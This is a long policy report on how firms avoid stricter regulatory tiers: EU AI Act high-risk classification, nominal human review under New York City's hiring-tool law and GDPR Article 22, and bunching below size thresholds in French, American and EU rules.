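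The European Commission responds most firmly to providers that present a system as useful for almost anything. If the provider does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission's draft treats them as part of the intended purpose, especially where they are feasible and easy to foresee, and the whole system becomes high-risk. Here too, a bare disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough. The rule applies to systems, such as a finished chatbot, and does not change the separate duties for the underlying models.

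DLA Piper (2026) reads the passage as "effectively" creating a presumption that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and warns that the test "may set a high bar". The firm notes that many providers of general systems advertise uses in recruitment, legal research and public administration. Such a provider would have to either stop advertising those uses and forbid them everywhere, or meet the high-risk duties for a product that most customers use to write emails.

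Most providers of general chatbots will probably prohibit their use for hiring. Such a chatbot is hard to test for hiring because it has no single set of users, training data or errors to test against. A provider that prohibits this use would lose only part of its sales, and some may lose even less because customers can ignore the rule.

### Splitting a system into parts

A provider could also divide a high-risk system into components that look harmless separately. The CV company might sell one module that extracts facts from CVs, another that counts how many of the employer's criteria each applicant meets, and a third that sorts a table by any column the user picks. The company could then claim the filter's procedural exemption for each one.

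Under the European Commission's draft, a combination of modules counts as a single AI system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. A module that would be exempt by itself loses its exemption within such a combination. The same rule covers AI agents that pass work to one another, which is useful now that teams of agents are common. A function stays exempt only if it is genuinely separable and does not feed into the decision. In the CV example, the software that books interviews would stay exempt, but the module that counts criteria would not.

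This reply is strong against one company that designs and sells all three modules. It is weaker when three unrelated companies each sell one module and the supermarket chain's IT department connects them. Only the chain intended the combination, so it would probably count as the provider of a system it built for its own use, although it may think it has only linked some office software.

### Labelling a health product as wellness

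The same problem arises with health products, because medical device law also depends on what the maker says a product is for. A 2016 US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the definition of a medical device if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The EU's Medical Device Regulation also excludes software intended for lifestyle and well-being.

In the EU, the way a developer describes an AI product can determine both whether it is a medical device and whether its AI is high-risk. An app that claims to treat depression is a medical device and will usually need a certificate from an outside body, which makes its AI high-risk through the product safety route. An app that claims to help people relax is not a medical device, and the Annex III list does not mention therapy or relaxation. Because device certificates are expensive, a small developer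 can save a great deal of money by offering relaxation rather than treatment on its app-store page.

Earkick's change from AI counsellor to "chatbot for self care" is one of the few relabellings on record. It happened in the United States and concerned therapy law, so it shows how a small firm reacts to a tier boundary, but not to the one discussed here. The case also shows why relabelling is hard to judge from outside. Dropping a medical claim it could not support makes a company's marketing more honest. But if distressed people keep using the app as a counsellor, they lose the protection of medical testing and may not have noticed that the description changed.

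The Commission's general rule on purpose applies here too, so a developer cannot call an app "wellness" in its terms while advertising it as relief for panic attacks. The high-risk list also covers some wellness products because it includes AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face, in most settings where this is not banned. Freshfields gives the example of call-centre software that analyses the pitch and volume of customers' voices to measure their satisfaction. The Commission does not count typed text as biometric data. A self-care app that detects sadness in its user's voice would therefore probably be high-risk whatever its label, but its developer could avoid this by having the app analyse typed messages instead.

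### Passing the duties to the customer

Under Article 25, terms of service that forbid high-risk uses help to pass the provider's duties to any customer who breaks those terms. Yew and her co-authors expect suppliers to be deliberately "unimaginative" about what customers might do, because suppliers don't have to test the uses they leave out. The researchers see a precedent in privacy law, where Microsoft argued that schools, rather than Microsoft, had to tell students what happened to their data.

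Suppose the supermarket chain licenses a writing assistant whose supplier forbids its use in hiring, and a store manager asks it to rank 60 applicants for a checkout job. The chain may then become the provider of a high-risk system. If so, it would need a conformity assessment, technical documentation for software it did not write, and evidence about training data it has never seen. The supplier has this information but, because it clearly ruled out high-risk uses, has no duty to hand over its documents. In 2026 the European Union added fines for firms that breach their duties to cooperate under Article 25, but the supplier could not be fined for withholding documents it had no duty to provide.

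Customers also become providers if they substantially modify a high-risk system. Yew and her co-authors expect some to try to avoid this by changing the system's behaviour through written instructions instead of retraining it, and then arguing that they modified nothing. That might work for a customer adjusting a tool that was already high-risk, but it should not work for the store manager, whose problem is the tool's new purpose, however its behaviour was changed.

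It is unclear whether a single request to a chatbot counts as changing its purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Until they appear, the draft guidelines on classification may shift more duties to customers than the drafters intended. Under the draft, exclusions must be clear and appear everywhere. A supplier that follows this advice is well protected if a customer breaks the rule, for example when a manager uses a chatbot to rank job applicants despite an exclusion. Such a manager is unlikely to have read either set of guidelines.

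### Objections from both sides

Civil society groups think the draft exempts too many systems. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the digital-rights group CDT Europe wants the Commission to state that a system which materially influences decisions is never exempt, even if it appears to meet one of the filter's conditions. Where the opening test and the conditions conflict, the more cautious reading would then apply. But providers would have less certainty, because a system's influence is harder to predict than the task it performs.

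CDT Europe also objects to particular exclusions, some of which would make reclassification easy. The draft generally treats software that grades pupils as high-risk, but not software that gives them feedback as they learn. A company could sell its exam-marking tool as a feedback tool and leave teachers to copy the marks into their reports. CDT Europe argues that feedback can shape what a pupil learns and should be in the same tier. The group also opposes suggestions to exclude systems based on linear or logistic regression, which are simple statistical methods, from the high-risk list. Lenders have scored borrowers with logistic regression for decades. If the method were excluded, a lender could leave the high-risk tier by replacing a modern model with an older one, while still refusing loans to much the same people.

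Companies' advisers mainly object that the rules are too broad, as DLA Piper does about general-purpose systems. The two sets of objections are largely about different products, so the Commission could accept some of each. The industry has a fair point that a general-purpose product used mostly for emails will become high-risk because its provider failed to forbid high-risk uses. But without the rule, a provider could advertise its chatbot to recruiters and still avoid the high-risk tier by disclaiming recruitment in a footnote.

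The Act required the Commission to issue final guidelines by 2 February 2026, but even the draft came out more than three months after that deadline. The consultation was extended by a month and ran until 23 July, according to a software vendor's guide, Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The final guidelines do not appear to have been published by early December.

### How banks graded their own risks

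Nobody can yet compare providers' use of the filter with an independent judgement of the same systems, so the best substitute is evidence from banking. HSBC's low risk rating for Mexico was a single case, but economists have measured banks' self-assessment more broadly under a different set of rules, on capital.

A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that it can absorb losses. Risky loans require more capital than safe ones. Under the Basel II rules, which Germany adopted in 2007, a bank could calculate how much it needed using risk weights fixed by the rules or, with its supervisor's approval, its own models of how likely borrowers were to default. A lower estimate of that likelihood meant the bank needed less capital, which made the loan cheaper to hold.

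*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2016) studied German loan records. Banks had switched to their own risk models in stages, so the economists could compare loans under those models with loans still under the fixed weights. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. If a bank expected 10 defaults in 1,000 loans, for example, the true figure would have been 15 to 20. Loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often than the others, yet required less capital. The banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests that they knew these borrowers were riskier than the official estimates implied. Honest error during the financial crisis could explain some of the missed defaults, but not the higher interest.

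Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' estimates of default risk on American loans that several banks had made jointly to one company. Because the banks were assessing the same borrower, differences between their estimates could not come from the borrower. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, as one would expect if they were trying to make their capital look adequate. Across a bank's portfolio, the gap could reach one percentage point, enough to improve its main capital ratio by as much as a third. The comparison does not show which banks were right, but the link with capital is hard to explain by differences in skill.

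Both studies support the view that firms underrate their own risk when a low rating saves them money. AI providers have more freedom to do this than banks in two respects. Supervisors had to approve the banks' models before use, but no official approves an AI provider's assessment. A bank also loses its own money when a borrower defaults, whereas most of the harm from a bad ranking falls on the rejected job applicant.

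A bank, however, could lower thousands of estimates slightly without any single one looking wrong, while an AI provider makes one yes-or-no claim about a product, and anyone who uses the product can see whether it ranks people. Underestimation should therefore be less common in plain cases, such as the ranking version of the CV tool, and more common near the boundary, where a provider can partly believe its own description in good faith. Economists could check the banks' estimates against recorded defaults, but no comparable record exists of good applicants whom a CV tool passed over. Researchers therefore could not tell from a database of exemptions alone, even a large one, how many were wrong.

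## Adding a human decision-maker to escape the rules

A firm can also have a person review the software's output and make the decision, without changing its software or marketing. Many laws on automated decisions apply only when software decides alone or carries a lot of weight. Under such a law, an employer may avoid every duty by having a recruiter approve each result. New York City has had a law of this type for hiring tools since July 2023, and it provides the most direct evidence of how firms respond.

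### Why the weight of the output matters

Legislators had sensible reasons for basing coverage on how much a tool's output counts in a hiring decision. Employers use computers at every step of hiring, so a law that covered every use would include a manager's list of applicants' phone numbers. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) expressly excludes spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters. Discrimination law already applies to decisions that people make. A test based on the output's weight also gives employers a reason to keep people in charge.

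Software companies have their own reason to want a narrow test. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies that would apply to AI only when it is a "controlling" factor in a decision.

The laws differ in how much human involvement exempts a tool. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In 2025, California's privacy regulator adopted one set of rules and its civil rights regulator adopted another on employment. Colorado replaced its 2024 law before that law took effect. To compare the laws, suppose a recruiter reads every CV and gives equal weight to the software's score, the applicant's experience and a short phone interview.

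| Law | Operative words | Does it cover this recruiter's tool? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | No, as the city defines those words |
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | No, if the recruiter really decides |
| California, privacy | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | No, if the review meets three conditions |
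| California, employment | "makes a decision or facilitates human decision making" | Yes |
| Colorado, 2024 | "makes, or is a substantial factor in making" | Yes, if the score could change the result |
| Colorado, 2026 | "materially influences" | Probably |

California's privacy regulator tried to rule out token reviewers by requiring the reviewer to know how to interpret the tool's output, to analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have the authority to change the decision. But the regulator also dropped a broader draft covering tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision.

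Colorado's 2024 law defined a "substantial factor" as AI output that assists in making a decision and is capable of altering its outcome. An employer could not have escaped that test by having a person sign off on the decision, because the AI's score could still alter the outcome.

### New York's three-part test

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

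The audit compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. In the city's example, a tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. The law sets no minimum ratio, but American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. An audit that reports a lower ratio therefore gives a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence of possible discrimination.

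The statute's phrase "substantially assist" could easily cover a ranking that a recruiter reads before choosing. Under the city's narrower rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement.

If the score counts for 40% and three other criteria count for 20% each, the employer needs an audit. If the score and the interview count for 45% each and references for 10%, the employer doesn't need one, even though the score carries more weight than in the first case. Most employers probably don't use percentages at all, and instead have a recruiter who glances at the score and then decides.

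The test is stricter for applications that nobody reads. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the 20 CVs the tool ranked highest, the tool alone has rejected the other 380. Under the city's rules, screening at this early stage needs an audit even if a person makes the final choice. To stay outside the law, an employer would have to consider something besides the tool's ranking for those 380 people, at least briefly.

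Data & Society, a New York research institute, objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the proposed rule covered only tools that replaced human judgement entirely or predominantly, even though a person usually makes the final decision. The final version nevertheless has the three-part test.

### What the students found

In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits and notices that the law requires. In October and November 2023, they searched employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined applicant might. The researchers then checked the students' findings and invited the employers to correct errors.

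| | Employers | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Other searches also found few published audits. About ten weeks after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black located five companies' results for a trade-press report, *NYC AI Audit Law*. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits.

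The study cannot show that nearly everyone was breaking the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding nothing. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might never have heard of the law, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have an audit and be keeping it private, have complied by emailing its notices, or have posted its documents where the students did not look. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that the public cannot tell a breach from a lawful decision that the law does not apply.

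Suppose 100 of the 267 employers with jobs in the city used scoring software. If only the 14 that published audits gave the score more weight than anything else, every employer met the audit duty. If 80 employers did, including those 14, the other 66 were in breach. The students would have found the same 14 reports in both cases. A larger sample would not help, because the number of employers that owed an audit depends on how recruiters inside each company weigh the score.

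Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Some may have used no scoring software, so the replies do not show that all 23 relied on a human reviewer. But some companies did make the human-reviewer argument, telling applicants on their websites that they did not rely solely on automated tools. That argument is wrong as stated, because the law also covers a tool that outweighs every other criterion. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool was not really covered. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York.

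Some employers that published no audit were probably hiding bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, if not most, fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The researchers calculated that an employer that ignored the law would risk at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination suit could cost far more. An employer with a bad audit therefore has a reason not to publish it, regardless of how its recruiters use the tool.

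The sample is also skewed towards employers that hire Cornell graduates for professional jobs. A supermarket chain with thousands of applicants for checkout work might rely on scores much more heavily, because it has less time for each person.

### The Comptroller's audit

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller found enforcement "ineffective". The auditors called the city's 311 hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of their calls never reached the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the agency responsible. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* adds that an operator told one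 caller to take the complaint to the employer.

The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. That is a poor result for the department, but all 32 companies had already published audits. Both reviews therefore checked only the paperwork of employers that had accepted the law, or at least behaved as if they had, and nobody examined the employers that had decided it did not apply to them.

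The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. But it had hardly looked for such evidence, and complaints are a poor way to enforce this law because an applicant who receives no notice does not know that software scored them, let alone how much the score counted.

The city accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor whether audits are up to date, consult the city's technology office, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why so few people complained, set up a process for finding unreported violations, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified. Interviewing recruiters might well reveal how much a score counts, but the city would mostly interview those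 at companies that had already drawn complaints. Wright and colleagues had thought the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it.

Cunningham and Witt (2026), two employment lawyers, still listed the audit's findings among the main developments for employers in August 2026. The department has since become generally more aggressive. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, describes the department's larger staff, new research division and early focus on algorithmic decisions.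 It advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

More inspectors could catch an employer that plainly gives its tool's score more weight than everything else, but not one that lawfully gives the score and the interview equal weight.

### How European courts treat a nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR looks even easier to escape, since it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. European privacy regulators closed part of the gap with guidelines that say a company cannot avoid the article "by fabricating human involvement" and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar approach in a case against Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that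 Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had judged her. SCHUFA gave her only general information, arguing that it merely supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. On that view, SCHUFA did not owe her a full explanation, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know the formula.

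The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

Under the ruling, the weight a score carries depends on what happens to the people scored. If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with poor scores, it makes little difference that an official signs each letter. By the same reasoning, a software company that scores job applicants could be making decisions under Article 22 if its customers reject nearly everyone with a low score, even though the company never meets an applicant. A regulator can check this by counting rejections, even though it cannot observe how much a score influenced a recruiter.

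The court gave no percentage, so a bank that refuses 60 of 100 applicants cannot be sure whether Article 22 applies. A high refusal rate also doesn't prove that officials deferred to the software, since they may have reviewed the same people carefully and agreed with it. Article 22 also protects people less than a high-risk tier does. It allows automated decisions in several circumstances, usually with a right to contest the result, and it does not require anyone to test the product before sale.

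### Whether the reviewer lowers the risk

The experiments suggest that people catch fewer of the software's errors than they would need to for a legal exemption for reviewed decisions to work as intended. Such an exemption would make sense if adding a reviewer made decisions much safer.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using simulated AI recommendations. With no AI, or with AI that had no racial preference, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90% of cases. Ordinary participants in an online experiment have less at stake than a recruiter who must work with the person hired, so the exact figure may not carry over. Still, most participants followed the AI's advice even though there was no penalty for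 ignoring it.

Professionals can also rely too heavily on AI advice. For the working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI advice they received. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each CV and more often accepted the recommendation automatically. A provider that improves its product may therefore make the people checking it less attentive, which is a problem for any law that relies on human review.

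*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But where people alone did better than the AI, the combination did better than either. So a reviewer is most useful where the software is weak and the reviewer knows more about the matter than it does.

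*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined an American child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced wrong risk scores. Staff, who also had other information about the family, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even though overriding a score could require a supervisor's approval. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges deciding on bail. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it would have, and the other 10% did better. An override therefore doesn't prove that the review was good, and a regulator that required a minimum number of overrides would get many bad ones.

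It also matters when the human decision-maker sees the AI's advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested ways of making 199 people think before accepting AI advice, such as requiring them to give their own answer first. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations of the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so an employer that wants its recruiters to be fast and satisfied has a reason to avoid those designs.

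A useful reviewer forms an opinion before seeing the score, has information that the software lacks, and has the time and authority to disagree. An employer could check for this by occasionally inserting a strong CV with a false low score and seeing whether anyone notices. New York's legal test requires none of this. It concerns how much weight the score receives, and a recruiter who gives a score and an interview equal weight can still be wrong about both.

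### The EU's purpose test and its cost

The AI Act takes the opposite approach to New York. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's summary of the European Commission's draft guidelines, a person's involvement has no effect on whether a system is high-risk, because it cannot change the purpose or field for which the provider intends the system. Human oversight is instead one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Wright and colleagues had recommended much the same change for New York, with coverage based on the tool's purpose, so that two applicants scored by the same software would have the same protection.

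A firm could still argue that its product is not an AI system because a person reviews its output. The Act's definition requires some autonomy, and Yew and colleagues point out that advice a person is free to ignore arguably has none. This argument looks weak, because the definition also covers software that only makes recommendations. Yew and colleagues also suggest that a firm might put the reviewer outside the EU, so that only the reviewer's decision reaches the EU. The Act's preamble is meant to prevent this, but no court has yet decided whether the Act covers a human decision based on an AI system's output.

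The purpose test gives firms no relief for reviewing applications more carefully than the law requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that a supermarket chain gets 6,000 applications a year and pays its recruiters €30 an hour. Spending four minutes on each application takes 400 hours and costs €12,000, while spending 15 seconds takes 25 hours and costs €750. Under New York's test, the extra €11,250 could take the chain out of the law's scope, as long as the score did not outweigh everything else. Under the AI Act, the chain stays in the same tier either way, although 15 seconds may fall short of the competent oversight the Act requires.

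The provider loses more, because complying would cost it more than the apprenticeship tool earned, even if every customer read each application carefully. The provider might then withdraw the tool, and applicants would lose a product that had perhaps done little harm, because people were checking it properly.

The rule is still easier to defend than an exemption for systems whose output people really review. A provider has to classify its system before selling it, when it cannot know how each customer will review the results, and later customers may be less careful than earlier ones. Under Local Law 144, coverage can depend on each employer's practice because the duties fall on employers, but this means nobody outside the company can tell who is covered. Any firm could get an exemption by claiming that its review was real, at least until an authority could easily check.

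The EU's rule also depends on oversight working. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the job the policies give them, so the policies make faulty systems seem more legitimate than they are. Green wants institutions to show that a form of oversight works before they rely on it. For the CV tool, this would mean testing recruiters and software together. A provider can do some of that testing, but only the chain can find out how its own recruiters use the tool when they are short of time and have hundreds of applications left.

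The exemption would cover a tool that flags missing sections or contradictions in assessments a firm's recruiters had already written, as long as it profiled nobody. This is the one lawful way for a firm to benefit from having its staff read every CV. The tool would save much less time than one that ranks candidates, so it would mainly appeal to employers that already meant to read the CVs.

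## Staying below numerical thresholds

Firms can avoid a stricter tier based on a number by keeping that number below the threshold or by reporting a figure lower than the true one. Such tiers still look harder to escape than tiers based on a product's purpose, because outsiders can count employees, users or dollars but cannot see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Economists have studied both ways of avoiding a threshold among French employers, American listed companies and American banks. There is far less evidence on AI developers, although some AI rules based on computing power already apply.

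### How economists detect threshold gaming

A numerical threshold creates a notch if a firm's total regulatory cost jumps when the firm crosses it. Suppose a rule costs €50,000 a year and applies to firms with 50 or more employees, and each extra employee adds €8,000 to a firm's annual profit. A firm that hires its 50th employee gains €8,000 and loses €50,000. It needs 56 employees before it earns more than it did with 49. A firm with enough work for 53 people would therefore earn more by stopping at 49, while one with enough work for 70 would earn more by growing and complying with the rule.

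Kleven and Waseem (2013), in *Using Notches to Uncover Optimization Frictions and Structural Elasticities*, developed a way to measure how people respond to thresholds, using notches in Pakistan's income tax, the incomes at which the tax owed jumps. They compared the number of taxpayers at each income with the number that a smooth distribution would predict. If people are avoiding a notch, there are more taxpayers than predicted just below it and fewer just above.

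| Employees | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 | 53–55 | 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms predicted | 104 | 102 | 100 | 98 | 96 | 276 | 88 |
| Firms observed | 110 | 194 | 60 | 73 | 81 | 258 | 88 |
| Difference | +6 | +92 | −40 | −25 | −15 | −18 | 0 |

There are 98 more firms than expected with 48 or 49 employees, and 98 fewer than expected with 50 to 55. But 472 firms still have 50 to 55 employees, even though each would earn more by shrinking to 49. Kleven and Waseem found a similar pattern among Pakistani taxpayers. Many bunched sharply just below tax thresholds, but most people who could have kept more money by earning slightly less did not respond. Some may not have known about the threshold or been able to adjust their income precisely. The number of bunched firms therefore understates how many would avoid a threshold if doing so were easy.

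The count also doesn't show how the firms stayed below the threshold. A firm that reports 49 employees may have stopped hiring, or it may have 52 employees and have left three off the form.

### French firms with 49 employees

French firms used to take on several duties when they reached 50 employees, including a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) examined tax records from 1995 to 2007 and found a sharp peak in the number of firms with 49 employees. About 12% of firms had exactly 49 employees two years running, compared with 4% at 47. From the shape of the distribution, they estimated that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour, and cost the whole economy 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely.

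The peak at 49 employees disappears in payroll records. In *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022) recalculated each firm's size from the records that employers must file for every worker, using the same definition of size as the tax form. The resulting distribution ran smoothly through 50, but the share of firms declaring fewer employees than they had rose at that point from about 50% to 70%. Careless bookkeeping would not explain the size of the understatements. Understating by one employee became more common at a true size of 50, understating by two at 51, and so on, so that the declared figure was exactly 49.

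Garicano and his co-authors had thought misreporting unlikely to matter much, because employers who lied to the authorities risked heavy fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. But according to the longer study by Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, a false headcount on the tax form brought no substantial penalty. The headcount did not affect the firm's tax bill, so tax inspectors had no reason to check it. Labour law used another definition of size, which employees and unions could not calculate without seeing every contract. The declared figure was often the only one they could look up, so a union searching for firms that owed their staff a works council would pass over a firm listed with 49 employees.

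Firms' duties depended on how many employees they declared. Askenazy and colleagues found that the share of firms with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25% to 60% once firms declared more than 49 employees.

Garicano and his co-authors have other evidence that firms really limited hiring. Just below the threshold, investment per worker was unusually high and annual hours rose by about 3.6%, as if firms were buying machines and paying overtime instead of hiring. They argue that firms had no reason to misreport investment or hours, but a false headcount can distort such ratios even when the other figures are accurate. If a firm with 51 employees declares 49, anything divided by the declared headcount looks about 4% too high. Misreporting probably explains much of the French peak. Some firms may still have stopped hiring, but the estimate of 3.4% of GDP is hard to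 defend because it assumes that firms above the threshold obeyed the rules.

A company could also stay below a threshold by splitting into two smaller ones. Garicano and colleagues found the peak among independent firms too, so splitting cannot fully explain it. The peak was less pronounced when they added up the employees of each corporate group, which suggests that some groups divided their staff between subsidiaries.

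### The $75 million audit threshold

American companies below an audit threshold changed their behavior more clearly. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their internal financial controls and have an outside auditor check the assessment. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, repeatedly postponed this duty for companies with a "public float" below $75 million. The float is the market value of shares owned by outsiders, excluding directors and controlling shareholders.

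*Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation* (Gao, Wu and Zimmerman, 2008) compares companies that had not crossed the $75 million float threshold with companies that had. A company that had crossed could become exempt only by shrinking far below $75 million, so it had little reason to manage its float around that figure. The paper also compares both groups with similar companies before the law. The exemption made companies 8.5 percentage points more likely to be below the threshold a year later. Overall, 77% of the sample was below it.

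Some companies made themselves smaller by investing less, paying more cash to shareholders and reducing the number of shares held by outsiders. Other methods mainly affected the measurement. The SEC measured the float on one day each year, at the end of the company's second financial quarter. In that quarter, exempt companies released more bad news and reported lower earnings, which would tend to lower the share price just before the test.

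Gao and her co-authors could not tell whether managers wanted to save shareholders the cost of the audit or to protect themselves from scrutiny. The US Government Accountability Office did find that compliance costs were 19% higher at non-exempt companies in a sample of 96, though the sample does not represent all listed companies. Audit costs generally rose when a company lost its exemption.

### Banks that stayed small

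The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 placed extra duties on American banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and further duties on those with more than $50 billion. In *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2022) found unusual numbers of banks just below both thresholds. They found no such bunching before the law, or at $20 billion and $40 billion, where no duties began, so a preference for round numbers alone cannot explain it.

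The three economists used the bunching to work out what the rules cost. In their model, a bank compares the cost of the duties with the profit it gives up by staying small. Let x be the bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. Staying at the threshold then costs the bank this share of its profit:

1 − (1 + ln x) / x

A bank whose preferred size is 10% above the threshold loses only about 0.4% of its profit by staying at the threshold, while one whose preferred size is twice the threshold loses about 15%. The first loss is small because the last few loans a bank makes as it nears its preferred size add almost nothing to profit.

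Alvero and his co-authors estimated that the duties that begin at $10 billion cost banks 0.41% of profits, and those that begin at $50 billion cost another 0.11%. By their formula, the cost at the lower threshold was enough to keep banks below it that would otherwise have grown to almost $11 billion. The total cost for a $50 billion bank was about $4.2 million a year. Banks' own estimates were usually much higher, which is a reason for caution about the compliance costs that AI companies report in surveys.

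The banks seem to have actually shrunk or slowed their growth. *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds* (Bouwman, Hu and Johnson, 2018) found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks. Customers can lose out as a result. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) studied a $250 million threshold that regulators introduced in 1995 under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law meant to encourage lending in poorer areas. Banks near the threshold slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications from those areas, and other banks did not make up the difference.

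Bunching also fades when a threshold is removed. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) covers a reform that removed the $50 billion threshold for large banks and added smaller steps in regulation at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion from 2020. Banks then bunched less below $50 billion, and about twice as many grew past it. Some bunching appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. But five banks crossed $100 billion after the reform, up from four before, so the new duties did not stop banks from growing.

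The method needs many firms near the threshold. Liberty Street Economics (2016), a blog of the New York Fed, reported anecdotes of banks staying just below the higher Dodd-Frank thresholds but found too few banks there to test the anecdotes. The Cleveland Fed's economists did not analyse the $700 billion threshold because only six banks had assets between $600 billion and $800 billion.

### Counting a platform's users

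Thresholds for digital services pose another difficulty, because firms can disagree in good faith about what to count. The EU's Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These platforms must assess the risks they pose to society, pay for independent audits and share data with researchers. Platforms publish their own user numbers every six months, and the European Commission decides which of them are "very large".

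Telegram reported 41 million EU users in February 2024. That August it gave no number and said only that it had significantly fewer than 45 million, the Digital Services Act's threshold for very large platforms. The European Commission began to check whether Telegram's figures were accurate. Private messaging does not count as an online platform under the Act, but public channels can, so Telegram could have far more users than it reported without having lied. Outsiders would need to know which features Telegram included to judge whether it counted carefully or chose a count that kept it below the threshold.

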